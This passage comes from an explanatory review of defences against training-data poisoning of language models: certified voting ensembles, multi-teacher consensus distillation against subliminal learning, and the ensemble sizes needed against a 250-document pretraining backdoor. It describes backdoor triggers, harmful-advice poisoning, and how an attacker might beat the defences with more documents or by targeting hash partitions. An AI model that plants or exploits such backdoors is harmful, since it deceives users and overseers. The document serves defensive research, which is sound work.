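To check a harmful phrase, the defender gives the models its first few tokens and computes how many poisons would force the next one. An attacker who wants the whole phrase must force every token in it, so the hardest token to force determines how many poisons the attack needs. Ghitu and Wicker use the count for the easiest token, which is safe but can underestimate this number. A more serious limitation is that validity covers only the wording the defender names, so the same advice in other words needs its own calculation.

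### Tool calls from 500 models

Ghitu and Wicker first tested the method on an agent that must call the right external tool. They took 50,000 examples covering 150 tools from the Toucan dataset and split them into 500 parts of 100. They fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, on each part. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They counted every valid tool call other than the right one as a harmful output.

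The median certificate was 249 changes, or 0.5% of the training examples. An ensemble of 500 models can certify at most about 250 changes, so nearly all of the models chose the same call for a typical request. Altering an example counts as two changes, so an attacker might need to alter only about half as many examples.

An attacker would find most of the ensemble's calls hard to change, but even without an attack it chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. All 500 models in the ensemble started from the same pretrained model, and the certificate doesn't cover a backdoor in that model.

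The main drawback is slow inference. Training all 500 models took under two hours on one graphics processor, but a single response took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running the models in parallel would reduce the time to about 0.3 seconds but require much more hardware. When Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned only the last three layers, responses were up to 5.9 times faster, presumably because the models could share the frozen layers' computation, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

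### Preference training with 20 models

The second test used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The data were Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, split into 20 parts. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the first token was certified. The last two columns are for nine changes, close to the most that 20 models can certify.

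| Model | Token can't change, 1 change | Token can't change, 9 changes | Harmful token can't be forced, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.64% | 45.54% | 54.78% |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.30% | 9.60% | 26.19% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.81% | 22.54% | 38.61% |

Rezaei and colleagues' run-off election raised stability at nine changes to between 42% and 62%. But the guarantees cover only short stretches of text. Against one change, a plain vote certified the first six tokens of an answer on average, and the run-off certified about eight. Against nine, a plain vote certified half a token or less.

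Validity lasted longer. As harmful outputs, Ghitu and Wicker used the dataset's helpful but potentially unsafe answers, and they fed the models the beginning of each. An attacker who made one change couldn't force the next token of the unsafe answer for the first 20 to 25 tokens on average. With nine changes, this fell to eight or nine tokens.

They also computed a collective certificate, which bounds the effect of one set of poisons on a batch of 100 prompts. They present it as a guarantee for conversations, in which an attacker succeeds only if the harmful answer persists through follow-up questions. The collective certificate raised first-token validity at nine changes to between 92% and 99%. It added less than ten percentage points to stability, so the much larger gain in validity deserves an independent check. The calculation also assumes the prompts are fixed, but in a real conversation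 the second question depends on the first answer.

Voting on phrases of five tokens instead of single tokens cut the work of checking validity to about a fifth and gave similar guarantees. Later phrases had larger certificates than earlier ones, but this was partly because the models tended to end in the same standard refusal, and votes for identical refusals are hard to overturn.

The two tests don't support Ghitu and Wicker's conclusion that supervised fine-tuning is much more secure than preference training, because the tests also differed in the task and the number of models. Choosing one of 150 tools leaves much less room for disagreement than writing an open-ended answer, and 500 models can certify 25 times as many changes as 20 models can.

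### A backdoor in the preference data

The certificates for 20 models cover at most a few poisons. To test a larger attack, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data so that a model would mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?". They compared one model trained on all the data with a vote among 20 models, each trained on one part of it.

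The vote lowered the attack's success rate in all 24 comparisons. Where the attack had worked best, its success rate fell from 40–49% to below 6%. For OLMo-1B and Tesla, for example, it fell from 48.9% to 5.73%. The attack was fairly weak against Gemma2-2B even without the vote, succeeding at most 13.3% of the time.

It isn't clear how much of this protection came from voting. The single model trained for 5,000 gradient steps and each member of the ensemble for 250, so that total training was the same. Each member therefore took far fewer steps on poisoned data, and might not have learned the backdoor even if it had trained on the full dataset. The paper doesn't report how often individual members responded to the trigger. Training one model on all the data for 250 steps would help separate the two effects. The attack also wasn't designed to defeat the ensemble.

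### Agreement among several teachers

A poisoning budget counted in examples is of little use when one supplier can poison the whole dataset it provides. *Defense via Consensus* (2026), by Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, therefore splits the data by supplier. One of its targets is subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. For example, when a model with a preference for eagles generates lists of numbers, another model trained on those lists develops the same preference. Such data contain little for a filter to detect, and Draganov and colleagues had found that data-level defences did not reliably stop a similar attack.

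The defence has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each supplier's dataset. These copies are the teachers.
2. Collect the prompts from all the datasets and have the teachers write new answers together, one token at a time.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the new answers.

Users get only the student, so the defence adds nothing to the cost of inference.

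There are two ways to combine the teachers' predictions. The minimum rule gives each token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, then rescales these minimums to add up to 100%. Suppose one supplier has taught its teacher to start answers with "Eagle". That teacher gives "Eagle" a probability of 90% and "The" 10%, while a second teacher gives them 2% and 98%. The minimums are 2% and 10%, which become 17% and 83% after rescaling. Averaging the two teachers' predictions would have given "Eagle" 46%.

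The base-relative rule compares each teacher's token probabilities with the base model's. If all the teachers have moved a token's probability in the same direction, the rule keeps the smallest change. Otherwise it uses the base model's probability. If the base model and the second teacher both give "Eagle" 2%, the result is 2%.

In the test of subliminal learning, two teachers based on Qwen3-8B learned to end their answers with a joke. One also trained on number lists from a model that liked pandas, and the other on lists from a model that liked eagles. The student still added the joke to 86.17% of its answers. Its preference for the two animals exceeded the base model's by a total of 0.55 percentage points.

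A more practical test combined a useful skill, recognising what a user's request is about, with harmful medical advice. Four teachers learned the skill, and one to three of them also trained on bad advice. The students recognised 86.4% to 87.5% of requests correctly, compared with 65.8% for the base model, and gave bad medical advice in only two to four of 80 answers. This worked even with three bad teachers, because a single clean teacher can block a change. When Narang and colleagues required only three teachers to agree, the students gave 1, 13 and 36 bad answers with one, two and three bad teachers respectively.

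Requiring all the teachers to agree also blocks useful behaviour that one supplier leaves out. When one of four datasets lacked the jokes, the teachers together produced none in 128 answers. When only three had to agree, they produced the jokes in 104. The defender therefore has to guess how many suppliers might share a harmful trait and how many will teach a useful skill.

The student can also lose some of the protection when it learns from the teachers. In a test with five bad teachers and one harmless one, the teachers together gave bad medical advice in 5 of 320 answers, and the student did so in 12. A model trained on all the data without the defence did so in 28.

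The method has no certificate, and the tests did not include suppliers who know the rule and design their data around it. One attacker could also pose as several suppliers. The researchers built all the datasets themselves. The bad medical teachers trained either on the same data with different random seeds or, in the test with five of them, on separate parts of one dataset. The experiments therefore can't show whether datasets from real suppliers differ enough for the method to work. The teachers and the student all start from the same base model, so the defence does not protect against a backdoor already in that model.

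### What voting would need against 250 documents

Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents could plant a gibberish backdoor during pretraining, regardless of model size. Certifying an ensemble against 250 inserted documents requires the winning token to lead by at least 500 votes, two per document, or 501 if the runner-up would win a tie. The defender therefore needs at least 500 models, even if they all agree. If the winner leads by 60% of the votes, the defender needs 834 models.

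Accepting a certificate that is valid but not exact doesn't lower the minimum number of poisons an attack needs. When 500 models agree on a token, forcing a different one takes 250 or 251 poisons, depending on how ties are broken.

Splitting pretraining data into 500 parts would produce very weak models. The largest model in the 250-document study had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Each part of that data would hold 520 million tokens, enough to train a 26-million-parameter model at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Training 500 models the size of the study's smallest, which had 600 million parameters, would take 6 trillion tokens, and the ensemble would have to run all 500 for every token it generates.

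Fine-tuning is easier to certify. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5-turbo needed at most 90 poisoned examples to succeed 80% of the time. A certificate against 90 needs at least 180 models. Splitting 100,000 examples among 180 models would give each about 555, several times as many as in the tool-call test. But the certificate would cover only the fine-tuning data.

The published results suggest that far fewer models might stop the 250-document attack in practice, though neither study tested this. The attack failed with 100 documents, so a model probably needs between 100 and 250 to learn the trigger. If a defender splits the 260 billion tokens into five parts, each part would contain about 50 of the 250 documents, and none of the five models should learn the trigger. Each model would train on 52 billion tokens, within the range the study covered. An attacker who knows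 the hash could put all 250 documents into one part, but would then control only one vote in five. The certificate for five models covers at most 2 poisoned documents, so nearly all of this protection would be unproven.

A backdoor that makes models produce gibberish is a weak attack on a voting ensemble, because poisoned models that output random tokens will rarely choose the same one and so split their votes. A backdoor that makes every poisoned model write the same sentence would be more dangerous.

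The attacker can respond by writing more documents. With 1,250, each of the five parts gets about 250. At the study's average length, all 1,250 total 2.1 million tokens, or 0.0008% of the training data. Doubling the number of parts doubles the number of documents the attacker needs, but also halves the data for each model. Generating another thousand web pages is probably much cheaper than collecting another 260 billion tokens of clean text.

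An attacker who knows the hash may need fewer than 1,250 documents, since poisoning three of the five models takes up to 750. On open-ended text, poisoning two may be enough, because there are often several reasonable next words. If the three clean models each choose a different word, two poisoned models that agree win the vote, and the attacker needs only about 500 documents. A secret hash would push the number back towards 1,250. Wang and Feizi's backdoor tests on ImageNet suggest that the number needed per model might also fall as the parts get smaller.
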